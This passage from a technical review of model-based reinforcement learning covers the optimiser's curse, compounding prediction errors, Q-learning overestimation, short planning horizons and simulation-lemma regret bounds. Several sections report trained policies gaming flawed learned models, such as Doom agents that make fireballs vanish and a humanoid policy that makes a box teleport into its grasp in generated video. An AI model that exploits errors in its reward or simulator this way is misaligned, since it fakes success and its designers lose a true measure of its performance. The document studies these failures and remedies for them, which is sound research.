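Planning over more steps increases the error in four ways. The planner selects again at every step, the number of possible plans grows exponentially, errors in earlier predictions carry into later ones, and the search can reach situations further from the model's training data.

### Selecting at every step

Suppose a plan has ten steps, with a choice between two actions at each. All the actions earn the same reward, but the model's estimate of each reward has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two estimates at each step is too high by 0.564σ on average. A planner that always picks the action with the higher estimate therefore overestimates its plan's total reward by an average of 10 × 0.564σ, or about 5.6σ, although its regret is zero because every plan earns the same.

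If someone had fixed the ten actions in advance, the errors would partly cancel, and the estimate for the plan would have a standard deviation of √10 × σ, or 3.2σ, around the correct value. Over a hundred steps, the standard deviation grows to only 10σ, while the average disappointment from choosing at every step grows to 56σ. With discounting, the disappointment of a very long plan approaches 0.564σ times the effective horizon, which is 5.6σ when γ is 0.9 and 56σ when γ is 0.99.

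These figures assume that each step has its own data. Suppose instead that the same two actions are available at every step, and the model pools the data from all ten steps to estimate their values. Each estimate then uses ten times as much data, so its noise falls to σ/√10 and the average disappointment falls to about 1.8σ. Pooling helps only because each estimate uses more data. If the model reused a single pair of estimates with noise σ at all ten steps, the average disappointment would still be 5.6σ. The disappointment would also vary more from one dataset to the next, because the same error would count ten times.

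### The number of plans

With two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 possible ten-step plans and over a million twenty-step plans. In the example, many of the 1,024 plans share steps and therefore errors. If each plan instead had an independent error with the same standard deviation of 3.2σ, the estimated value of the best-looking plan would be too high by about 10.3σ. Many real problems lie between these two cases, because plans that diverge early lead to different situations with separate estimates.

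The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the disappointment does not grow exponentially, because the highest of many normal errors rises very slowly as more errors are added. Even if every plan had an independent error, the average disappointment could not exceed about 1.2σ per step.

### Predictions that feed later predictions

A model usually predicts the tenth step from its own prediction of the ninth. Suppose a listener continues after each song with probability 0.9, but the model estimates 0.95. The error is small for one song, but over ten songs the model predicts a 60% chance that the listener stays to the end, when the true chance is 35%. Over thirty songs it predicts 21%, when the true chance is 4%.

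If each prediction starts from the previous one, keeps all of its error and adds one unit more, the errors over ten steps are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which total 55. Over twenty steps they total 210, nearly four times as much. Some environments magnify errors, while others dampen them, as when a thermostat returns a room to the same temperature whatever happened an hour ago. The model's own predictions can also be unlike any situation in its data, which may make its next prediction worse.

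Errors compound over the steps of a plan, making the estimates for long plans less accurate, so a planner that picks the highest estimate has larger errors to select from. Compounding doesn't by itself bias estimates upwards, since the estimate for a fixed plan could also be too low. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises the link between model error and planning depth with a "safe horizon", within which a model cannot seriously misrank two policies.

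### Steering into thin data

Suppose a music service has recorded 500 ten-song sessions, choosing at random between two kinds of song at each step. It has about 250 examples of each first choice, but about 61% of the 1,024 possible sequences never occur in the data. If listeners' reactions depend on everything they have heard so far, the model must extrapolate the end of most ten-song plans.

Errors tend to be larger where data are thin, and a long plan can use the same error repeatedly. If the model overrates a transition by 1, this adds 1 to the estimated value of a plan that uses the transition once, but 50 to that of a plan that uses it every second step for a hundred steps.

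In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) analysed the worst case using a second decision problem in the same environment, where the reward at each step is the size of the model's prediction error. They proved that, under a smoothness assumption, the model's error in estimating any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest value any policy can reach in this second problem. An ordinary planner maximises predicted reward rather than error, but it will still move towards errors that raise the prediction.

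### Overestimation in value learning

Many systems don't compare whole plans. They learn the value of each action in each state, then pick the action with the highest value. In *Q-learning*, the best-known method of this kind, the system takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate of the action's value towards:

reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state)

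The highest of several noisy value estimates tends to be too high. Later updates pass this overestimate back to earlier actions. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy in a fitted model, takes a maximum of this kind at every step.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect for noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. If the next state has n equally good actions, each update is too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the average overestimate is 0.06 per update. If the same happens at every later state, it builds up to 0.6. Thrun and Schwartz expected a strong effect in navigation, where several movements are often about equally good, and a weak one in games, where few moves are good.

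Overestimation can also change which action looks best. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an action's value should rise as the system gets closer. Far from the goal, the rises are tiny, so a small overestimate can reverse the order of the values. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, in a worst-case scenario with a 60-step path and five actions at each step, learning should fail if ε exceeds 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, even the most successful learning method failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of the less successful networks often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although the largest possible reward was 1.

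Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested Q-learning on roulette. The system could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which earned nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After updating every action 100,000 times, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. By then, chance variation in the payouts could explain an error of only a cent or two per bet. Most of the overestimate must have built up early, when the averages were much noisier. It faded slowly because every bet leads back to the same state, so each update relied on values that were already too high. A learning rate that gave more weight to recent updates still produced values of about $9.60.

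The problem remains with neural networks. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) reports that overestimation is pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms and can persist throughout training when updates rely on other imperfect estimates.

### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's remedy is to split the data at random into two sets and estimate every action's value from each. The system picks the action with the highest estimate in the first set, then uses the second set's estimate for that action. Luck in the first set has no effect on the second, so the second estimate is right on average. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values and swaps their roles at random.

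This *double estimator* still has an error, because the update requires the value of the best action and the action chosen with the first set is sometimes worse. The estimate is too low by the average difference in true value between the best action and the chosen one (the average regret). The error is zero if all the actions are equally good.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each half of the data gives estimates with a standard deviation of 1. A double estimate uses the first half to choose an action and the second half to estimate its value. This chooses the wrong action 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76. A single estimate, which takes the higher of the two values estimated from all the data, averages 1.08, which is closer to the correct value of 1. But if both actions are worth 0, the double estimate is right on average, while the single estimate is 0.40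 too high on average.

In the roulette game, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them. In a small grid world with noisy rewards, it earned much more than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was not much more accurate.

Van Hasselt proved that Double Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if it stores every value separately and tries every action in every state infinitely often. Systems that approximate values have no such guarantee. *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* (Ren, Zhu and Hu, 2021) showed that underestimation in such systems may create several stable but suboptimal solutions. Double estimation also can't correct an error that both halves of the data share, such as one caused by situations missing from both.

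### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

Planners often save computing time by looking fewer steps ahead than a task requires. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning fewer steps ahead can also produce a better policy when the model comes from limited data.

Their argument compares planning with fitting a predictor, where overfitting occurs if there are too many candidate rules for the amount of data. In planning with known rewards, the candidates are all the policies that would be optimal under at least one transition model. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the transition model is irrelevant and there is only one candidate, unless actions tie. As γ rises, the set of candidates gains policies and never loses any. For γ close enough to 1, a problem with ten states and two actions has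 at least 256 candidates out of 1,024 policies. A planner with a low γ has fewer candidates to choose from, so errors in the transition model have less influence on its choice.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss, meaning the regret from the worst starting state. Let H be the planner's effective horizon, H* the task's effective horizon and R the largest possible reward. Let n be the number of observations of each action in each state, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of policies that could be optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ:

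loss ≤ (H* − H)R + 2H²R × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is therefore often intermediate, and it lengthens as data accumulate.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, each with an effective horizon of 100 steps. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 recordings, each of ten random actions, so the smallest datasets averaged only 2.5 observations per state and action. They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. The loss fell and then rose as γ increased, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. Even with 50 recordings, the best γ averaged no more than about 0.65, an effective horizon of roughly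 three steps. In a related test, the policy's value in the fitted model kept rising with γ even after its true value had begun to fall.

A planner can overfit even with a perfect simulator if it can run only a limited number of simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that simulates possible futures before each action. Planning to an intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000.

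The mathematical limit is too loose to set the horizon in practice. Arumugam and colleagues calculated it for the same kind of environment. According to the limit, planning should consider only the immediate reward with fewer than 50,000 samples and the full horizon with more than 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate horizons worked best with about 25 observations or fewer per state and action. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and scores the resulting policies in a model fitted to the rest. The loss was close to that of the best fixed γ for each amount of data, although they warn that values estimated from a small validation set are biased.

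A short horizon is also a poor choice for some tasks. If the main reward arrives after twenty steps, a planner with an effective horizon of three will give it almost no weight. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a lower discount factor can help in environments that mix quickly, where the effects of early actions soon fade. The random environments probably favoured short horizons for this reason, since each action could lead to half of the ten states. The paper also notes that other research has found a lower discount factor harmful in some settings.

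### Three ways to restrain a planner

Shortening the horizon is one form of *regularisation*, which means restricting a method to reduce overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues proved a general result for a planner that may choose only from a restricted set of policies. Its regret is at most the value lost by leaving out better policies, plus twice the model's largest error about any policy in the set. As the set grows, the first part can only shrink and the second can only grow.

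They tested three restrictions. The first was a lower discount factor, which reproduced the pattern that Jiang and colleagues had found.

The second method was to plan as if the system would take a random action with probability ε at each step. This favours plans that still work after an occasional random move, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's errors. Raising ε had nearly the same effect as lowering the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may also shorten the effective horizon, because they make later states less predictable.

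The third restriction was to use a smaller neural network for the policy. The researchers trained policies inside a learned model of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, and varied the size of the policy network from 1 to 2,000 units. Larger networks kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real game. Poor data coverage or an inadequate model may have caused much of this decline, since a single learning algorithm had generated all the data and the model was small. Scarce data are an unlikely explanation, because the model's data came from 40,000 episodes of 200 steps.

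### Why a more accurate model can give a worse plan

A model with a lower average error can mislead a planner more than one with a higher average error. Suppose 99% of the data come from familiar situations and 1% from unusual ones. Model A misjudges rewards by 0.1 in familiar situations and by 5 in unusual ones, for an average error of about 0.15. Model B is off by 0.5 everywhere. If model A's errors in the unusual situations are overestimates, a planner using it may spend every step there and overestimate its reward by 5 each time. With model B, it could overestimate by at most 0.5 per step.

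Researchers call this problem *objective mismatch*, because the algorithm fits the model to make predictions, but the planner uses it to choose actions. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static would predict the scene poorly, but it could still give every policy its correct value. If the model has limited capacity, fitting it to the static may make it predict the relevant movements less accurately.

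*Value-aware model learning* addresses the mismatch by giving more weight to prediction errors that change the estimated value. For example, a music model might predict that a song will leave a listener calm when it actually leaves them energetic. This mistake doesn't change the estimated value if the best playlist from either state is worth 8, but it changes the estimate by 6 if one is worth 8 and the other 2.

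But these values depend on the policy, which the planner chooses only after it has a model. Dann and colleagues note that value-aware methods weight errors for a fixed policy, whereas a planner may switch to a different one. They instead fit the model against an opponent that looks for the policies whose values the model misjudges most, and collect more real data where those policies lead. They report that this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and that policies trained entirely in simulation performed nearly as well as possible in the real environment. However, the method needs new trials in the real environment, which an offline system cannot run.

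## What happens when agents are trained inside learned models?

Researchers can run a policy trained inside a learned model both in that model and in reality, then compare the scores to measure how much worse it does in reality.

### An imagined game of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is an early and influential comparison of this kind. It uses a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained an agent entirely on the network's predictions.

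Some agents found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agents moved in a way that made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were easier to find because the agents could read the model's internal memory.

They reduced the problem with a setting called temperature, which scales the randomness of the model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, its predictions are as random as its fit to the data implies. Raising the temperature makes the imagined game less predictable.

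| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. Choosing the temperature with the highest imagined score would have meant choosing the worst of the five settings.

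The largest gaps come from models that the researchers deliberately made too predictable by lowering the temperature. These models rarely produced the sudden change in which a monster fires. The gap was 1,893 steps at a temperature of 0.10 and 277 steps, which is still substantial, with the model as fitted.

At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because the model's version was harder. Extra randomness makes it difficult for an agent to exploit a precise error in the model, but too much leaves the agent little to learn from. At 1.30, the agent's score in the model almost exactly matched its score in the real game, but it survived 339 fewer steps there than the agent trained at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore couldn't find the best temperature by choosing the model that predicted scores most accurately, and needed scores from the real game.

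### Robots that practise in generated video

More recent studies use video generators with up to about 5 billion parameters. Given recent camera images and a sequence of robot movements, these networks generate the footage that the robot's cameras would record. The policy often starts as a *vision-language-action model*, a network already trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers then test the trained policy on a physical robot.

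In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch for three robots. An arm had to push a T-shaped block into a set position, a four-legged robot to push a cube into a football goal, and a humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The world models learned from recordings of unstructured play with the robots, ranging from 4 hours for the arm to 16.5 hours for the humanoid.

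The humanoid's policy soon learned to exploit errors in its model. In one generated video, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box slid towards it. Both videos scored well because the reward model evaluated only the generated images.

The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks failed. They added recordings of these runs to the training data, refitted the model and trained the policy again. They repeated this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data in total, after which the model no longer produced those errors in the examples they show.

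The final policies succeeded in 9 of 10 real trials with the block, 9 of 10 with the cube and 8 of 10 with the box. These figures don't show how much the patching contributed, since they come from policies trained after all seven rounds. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations also lifted the box in 7 of 10 trials.

The quality of the model also mattered greatly. The method normally uses a large network to generate the video and a small one to calculate how a change in the policy would affect the reward. When Amigo and colleagues used the small network for both jobs, the policies failed in all 30 real trials. On the humanoid task, repeated predictions from the small network also varied much less than the size of its errors warranted. A planner that used that variation to detect errors would therefore have relied too much on the model.

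### Why the policy's own mistakes are useful data

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar exploit with a robot arm that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After training in the model, the policy learned to move in front of the cube. The model did not accurately predict the effect of that movement, so it gave the policy credit for a poor approach. The researchers recorded the trained policy on the real robot and used the recordings to refit the model.

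They then restarted the policy from its original version and trained it in the refitted model, so any further gain didn't come from training the same policy for longer. Each success rate below comes from 30 physical trials.

| Stage | Placing a cup on a plate | Pushing a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in a model | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After training in the original model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
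| After training in the refitted model | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The refitted model produced four more successes on each task. Refitting may have helped by removing harmful errors, but differences of this size could also arise by chance.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model needs examples of attempts that narrowly fail. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a video model trained on them may show a successful grasp even when the gripper would miss. For the real cup task, the generated video showed the correct outcome, success or failure, in 90% of test cases. When the researchers left out the near misses, this fell to 54%.

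Refitting the learned model on the new policy's behaviour can help more than adding data from the old policy. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *WoVR*, using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks, in place of the real world. They fitted a video model to 1,500 recorded attempts by the starting policy, trained the policy inside it, and measured success on two sets of tasks. The starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time and the trained one 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the starting policy to the video model's data raised success only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 attempts by the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

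Both of the larger datasets held 2,500 attempts, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. The partly trained policy had reached situations that the starting policy rarely did, and the model needed data from them. This explanation also fits the training curves. Before the refit, success in the model kept rising while success in the benchmark lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved more closely together.

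Like Dann and colleagues' method, refitting needs new trials in the real environment. For a robot, this means running a flawed policy on the real machine, which may be impossible if a failed trial could injure a person or break the robot.

### Shortening the imagined run

Errors compound, so the end of a long imagined run tends to be the least reliable. WoVR therefore starts some runs from a recorded moment shortly before the policy usually fails, such as the approach to a grasp. The model then has fewer steps in which to make errors before the part of the task that matters. Without these later starting points, success on the two sets of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

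WoVR also improved policies on physical robots, with 30 trials for each of six tasks. Success rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on an AgileX Piper, whose control is noisier. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a learned model without these precautions, reached 65% on the Franka and 19% on the Piper.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to robots with several cameras. The researchers recorded 120 attempts at each of six tasks on a real robot, then trained one policy for all six inside a model without collecting further data. Average success on the real robot rose from 39% to 56%.

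They also studied a much longer task, packing a phone into a box, which has four stages and takes about 700 control steps. When the model simulated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the policy would complete the later stages. Its estimates were closer to the real results when it simulated each stage separately, starting from real images recorded at the beginning of that stage.

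The researchers trained policies on either imagined runs of the whole task or single stages of it, then tested each policy in 20 real attempts at the full task. The starting policy packed the phone 30% of the time. Training on whole runs raised this to 50%, or 55% with a separate reward for each stage. Training on single stages, with equal practice on all four, raised it to 75%. With only 20 attempts per policy, the gap between 55% and 75% is uncertain.

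### Discounting suspicious success

A system can instead keep the long run but trust its reward less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to estimate how badly each short piece of generated video departs from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers in this field call such departures *hallucinations*. The system then reduces the reward for that piece:

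adjusted reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × original reward

α sets the strength of the discount, and the main experiments used 0.3. At that setting, a success with the worst possible hallucination score still keeps 70% of its reward, while an accurately simulated failure gets none. The discount therefore weakens the incentive to exploit the model but doesn't remove it. Setting α to 1 would remove the reward in the worst case, but it would also discard more of the useful practice that imperfect videos provide.

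Visual quality was a poor guide to which videos were hallucinated. The researchers compared several detectors with human judgements of 50 video pieces. Given one hallucinated piece and one accurate piece, the trained network rated the hallucinated one as more likely to be hallucinated about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the hallucinated videos in this small sample tended to look better than the accurate ones.

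In simulation, discounting raised the success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% on one set of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. On that third set, an α of 1 gave 66.2%. The researchers compared values of α on the same test results, so the best result is subject to the optimiser's curse.

On a real humanoid, the policy trained with discounting succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across two tasks, compared with 29 for a version of WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. A lead of three successes over the WoVR version is too small to establish that discounting helps. The detector can also make mistakes, and training on the adjusted reward can push the policy towards videos whose errors the detector misses.

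### A flawed model can still improve a policy

Exploitation doesn't always cancel out the benefit of training. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the policy that had learned to move in front of the cube still pushed it into the dustpan more often than the starting policy did. The phone-packing policy also improved after training on long imagined runs that exaggerated its success. Suppose training raises imagined success from 40% to 90%, and errors in the model account for 30 points of the increase. Real success would still rise from 40% to 60%.

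*PlayWorld* offers more evidence that a model can be useful without being fully accurate. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a robot play with objects largely unsupervised, sometimes overnight. One network proposed tasks based on the scene, and another attempted them. The robot often missed its grasp, knocked objects over or let them slip, and all of this became training data for a video model.

The researchers then trained policies in that model, starting from policies that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations. They report that success outside the model rose by up to 65%, even though the model still sometimes hallucinated. The policies also learned to recover from mistakes, for example by scooping up an object. Training in a model fitted to human demonstrations helped less, and success outside the model began to fall as the policy exploited failures that the model treated as successes.

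The model based on play had up to 30 hours of data, compared with only 6 hours of demonstrations, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference. With 6 hours of each, the two models predicted successful attempts about equally well, but the one based on play predicted missed grasps and collisions better. But variety alone was not enough. A model fitted to 6 hours of people playing freely with the objects gave the worst predictions of how often policies would succeed. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human play differed too much from what the policies would do.

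The training method may also have limited exploitation. It left the starting policy unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which that policy generates its movements. This probably kept the robot closer to behaviour the model could predict than training the whole policy would have.

A model that predicts success well for existing policies may still fail once a policy is trained against it. Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success across 18 policies, and Zhou and colleagues found one of 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. But the 18 policies had learned from human demonstrations, and Zhou and colleagues made their comparison before training any policy in the model, so no policy in either comparison had been able to learn to exploit the model's errors.

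### Is model error to blame?

When a policy trained inside a learned model does badly, the model's errors may not be the main cause. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator in existing methods for offline reinforcement learning. If model error were the main problem, the policies should have improved, but the methods failed completely.

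Their explanation is that these methods use the values of some states without ever correcting them. To limit compounding errors, the methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. They update the value of every state in a simulated run except the last, whose existing value estimate stands in for all later rewards. Sims and colleagues call states that appear only at the end of simulated runs *edge-of-reach* states.

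Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered positions. The data cover positions 0 to 4, each simulated run lasts three steps, and no position earns any reward. A run that starts at 4 can pass through 5 and 6 and end at 7, but no run continues from 7. If the network happens to assign position 7 a value of 10, and γ is 0.9, the method will learn values of 9 for position 6, 8.1 for position 5 and 7.3 for position 4. The policy will then send the robot towards position 7, even though every simulated movement and reward is correct.

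This is the overestimation that Thrun and Schwartz described in value learning, but here the agent gets no new experience that might correct it. The overestimation can also grow, because a network that raises its estimate for position 6 may also raise its estimate for position 7. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the edge-of-reach states in a simple test environment and changed nothing else, the policy learned successfully.

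Uncertainty penalties lower the value of actions where several learned models disagree. Given this result, they may have worked partly because the models tend to disagree near the edge of the data, where the uncorrected values also lie. With a perfect simulator there is no disagreement, so no penalty restrains those values. Sims and colleagues instead train several value networks and use a low estimate where they disagree. Simulating for longer also helps, because fewer states are then reachable only at the end. NEUBAY, a Bayesian method, uses longer simulations without an uncertainty penalty.

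The test shows that methods which combine short simulated runs with learned values can fail even without model error, but it doesn't show that model error is harmless. The Doom agent learned from its total score over whole games and had no such values, so the edge-of-reach problem can't explain why it did so badly. WoVR, WoVR+ and *World-VLA-Loop* compare groups of imagined attempts and reinforce the better ones, also without estimating the value of a final state. When a box teleports in the generated video, the model's prediction is plainly wrong.

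To isolate the model's contribution in methods of this second type, Zhou and colleagues changed only the environment in which the policy trained, keeping the starting policy, reward model and training algorithm the same. They used RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. The table gives success over 256 random starting positions. Ctrl-World is an earlier video model.

| Where the policy trained | Adjusting a bottle | Pressing a bell |
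|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR's model, with three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+'s model | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The benchmark itself, with a matched budget | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| The benchmark itself, with no limit on trials | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Here training in the true environment, the benchmark itself, gave the best results, the opposite of what Sims and colleagues found. Among agents trained in learned models, success was higher when the model predicted the benchmark's video more accurately. Unlimited training in the benchmark beat training in the best model by only 3 to 5 percentage points. With a matched number of trials, training in the benchmark did much worse than training in that model, which is the practical reason for using a learned model despite its errors.

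Even with this type of method, a poor result can have another cause. In the phone-packing study, one policy practised each stage as often as full runs would have reached it, so it had less practice on the last stage. It packed the phone in 20% of attempts, while the policy that used the same model and rewards but practised all stages equally succeeded in 75%. The first policy usually reached the last stage but completed it in only 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 for the second.

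## How much can an inaccurate model cost, and what do regret bounds guarantee?

The Doom and robot experiments measured how much particular policies lost in reality. A *regret bound* is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the loss in advance, for any environment that meets its assumptions.

### Splitting regret into three parts

Let b be the best plan and c the chosen one, with true values V and estimated values V̂. Regret is V(b) − V(c), which is the sum of:

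- V(b) − V̂(b), the amount by which the model underestimates the best plan
- V̂(b) − V̂(c), the best plan's lead over the chosen plan in the model
- V̂(c) − V(c), the disappointment

The estimated values cancel, so the sum is exact. In the earlier example, the chosen plan had an estimate of 12 and earned 9, while the best plan would have earned 10. If the best plan's estimate was 11, the three parts are −1, −1 and 3, which add up to the regret of 1.

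A planner that optimises fully picks the plan with the highest estimate, so the truly best plan never has a higher estimate than the chosen one. If the search stops early, at a plan whose estimate is 0.5 below the highest, the truly best plan's estimate can be up to 0.5 higher than the chosen plan's, and this gap can add up to 0.5 to the regret.

If the model never overestimates a plan, disappointment can't be positive, and regret is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best plan. An accurate estimate of the best plan is then enough to keep regret low. If the model never underestimates a plan, regret is at most the disappointment.

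Correctly predicting the best achievable value guarantees much less. Dann and colleagues note that two environments can have the same best value but share no near-optimal policy. A planner could therefore predict the best value exactly and still choose a plan that achieves far less.

### The simulation lemma

To turn the split into a bound, we need to know how far the model can misjudge a policy's value. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced a bound on this error, now known as the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to study how a system should explore an unfamiliar environment.

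Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let e be the model's largest error about an expected reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. For example, if a listener stays with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.91, the model misplaces 0.01. With an effective horizon of H, the usual form of the lemma is:

value error ≤ eH + δH(H − 1)

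The proof follows one step of a policy. Let E be the model's largest error about the policy's value from any state.

1. The model can misjudge the immediate reward by up to e.
2. It can misplace up to δ of the probability of the next state. A state is worth between 0 and H, so this adds an error of up to δH, which the discount reduces to γδH.
3. It can also misjudge the value of the next state itself by up to E, which the discount reduces to γE.

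So E ≤ e + γδH + γE. Subtracting γE from both sides and multiplying by H gives E ≤ eH + γδH², which is the lemma because γH = H − 1.

The horizon is squared because a wrong transition can lose all the reward the policy would have earned afterwards, up to H, and the model can make such an error at each of roughly H steps. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability but gets all rewards right, the limit is 0.9 for a horizon of 10 and 99 for a horizon of 100.

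The lemma holds for every policy at once, including whichever one the planner selects, so the optimiser's curse can't invalidate it. This guarantee requires e and δ to be the largest errors over all states and actions, not average errors on test data.

### The tightest possible limit

The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step. After 150 steps it would have misplaced 150%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting by tracking how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At each step they keep at least a share 1 − δ of their previous overlap, so after 100 steps with a 1% error they still share at least 37% of their probability. This leads to:

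value error ≤ H − (1 − e)H / (1 + (H − 1)δ)

With correct rewards and δ = 0.01, the two limits compare as follows.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Usual limit on value error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

For small errors the two limits nearly agree. For long horizons the usual limit exceeds the highest possible value, so it guarantees nothing.

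Lobel and Parr also showed that no smaller limit is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a music service earns 1 per song from a listener who never leaves, but its model predicts a 1% chance that the listener will leave for good after each song. With a horizon of 100, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 50.3, and the error exactly equals the limit. The mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.

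The split limits regret to at most twice the value error, because the model can underestimate the best plan by at most the value error and overestimate the chosen plan by at most the same amount. With a 1% model error, the bound is 1.65 out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10, and 99.5 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100.

### Which errors affect a policy's value?

In a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, Jamieson gives the lemma as an exact equation for a model with correct rewards. To find the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value, we follow the policy through the model. At each step, we use the policy's true values to calculate the average value of the next state under the real transition probabilities and under the model's, and take the difference. The error is the discounted sum of these differences.

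The equation shows why value-aware model learning gives more weight to errors that change the estimated value. If the model wrongly moves one percentage point of probability from a state worth 2 to a state worth 8, it adds 0.06 (before discounting) to a policy's estimated value each time the policy reaches the affected transition, but adds nothing if the policy never reaches it.

Dann and colleagues accordingly recommend also weighting errors by how often the relevant policies visit the states where they occur.

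### A bound for short simulated runs

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues studied whether a system should simulate only a few steps at a time. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), collects real data with the current policy and fits a model to them. It then simulates many k-step runs from recorded states and trains the policy on the results. It repeats these steps as the policy improves.

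Their bound compares the new policy's true value with its value under a mixed scheme, in which the old policy acts in the real environment and the new policy then acts for k steps in the model. Let R be the largest reward. Let p be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since it collected the data, and m the model's average error in the states that the new policy reaches. After simplification, the bound is:

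true value ≥ value under the mixed scheme − 2RH(γᵏHp + km)

The term γᵏHp comes from relying on situations that the old policy reached, and the term km comes from model errors. Adding a step to a simulated run of k steps reduces the first term by γᵏp and increases the second by m, so a longer run improves the bound only while γᵏp is greater than m.

Janner and colleagues had first derived a more cautious version of the bound. It used the model's error on the old policy's states, m, and assumed that this error could rise by 2p when the policy changed. Each extra step then added m + 2p to the possible loss and reduced it by at most p, so the best run length was zero, which, taken literally, means not using the model at all.

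They then measured how the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error rose more slowly when the model had more data. With this measured rate in place of the worst case, the bound can favour runs longer than zero steps. But m now depends on extrapolation, because the system has to estimate the model's error in states that the new policy has not yet visited in reality.

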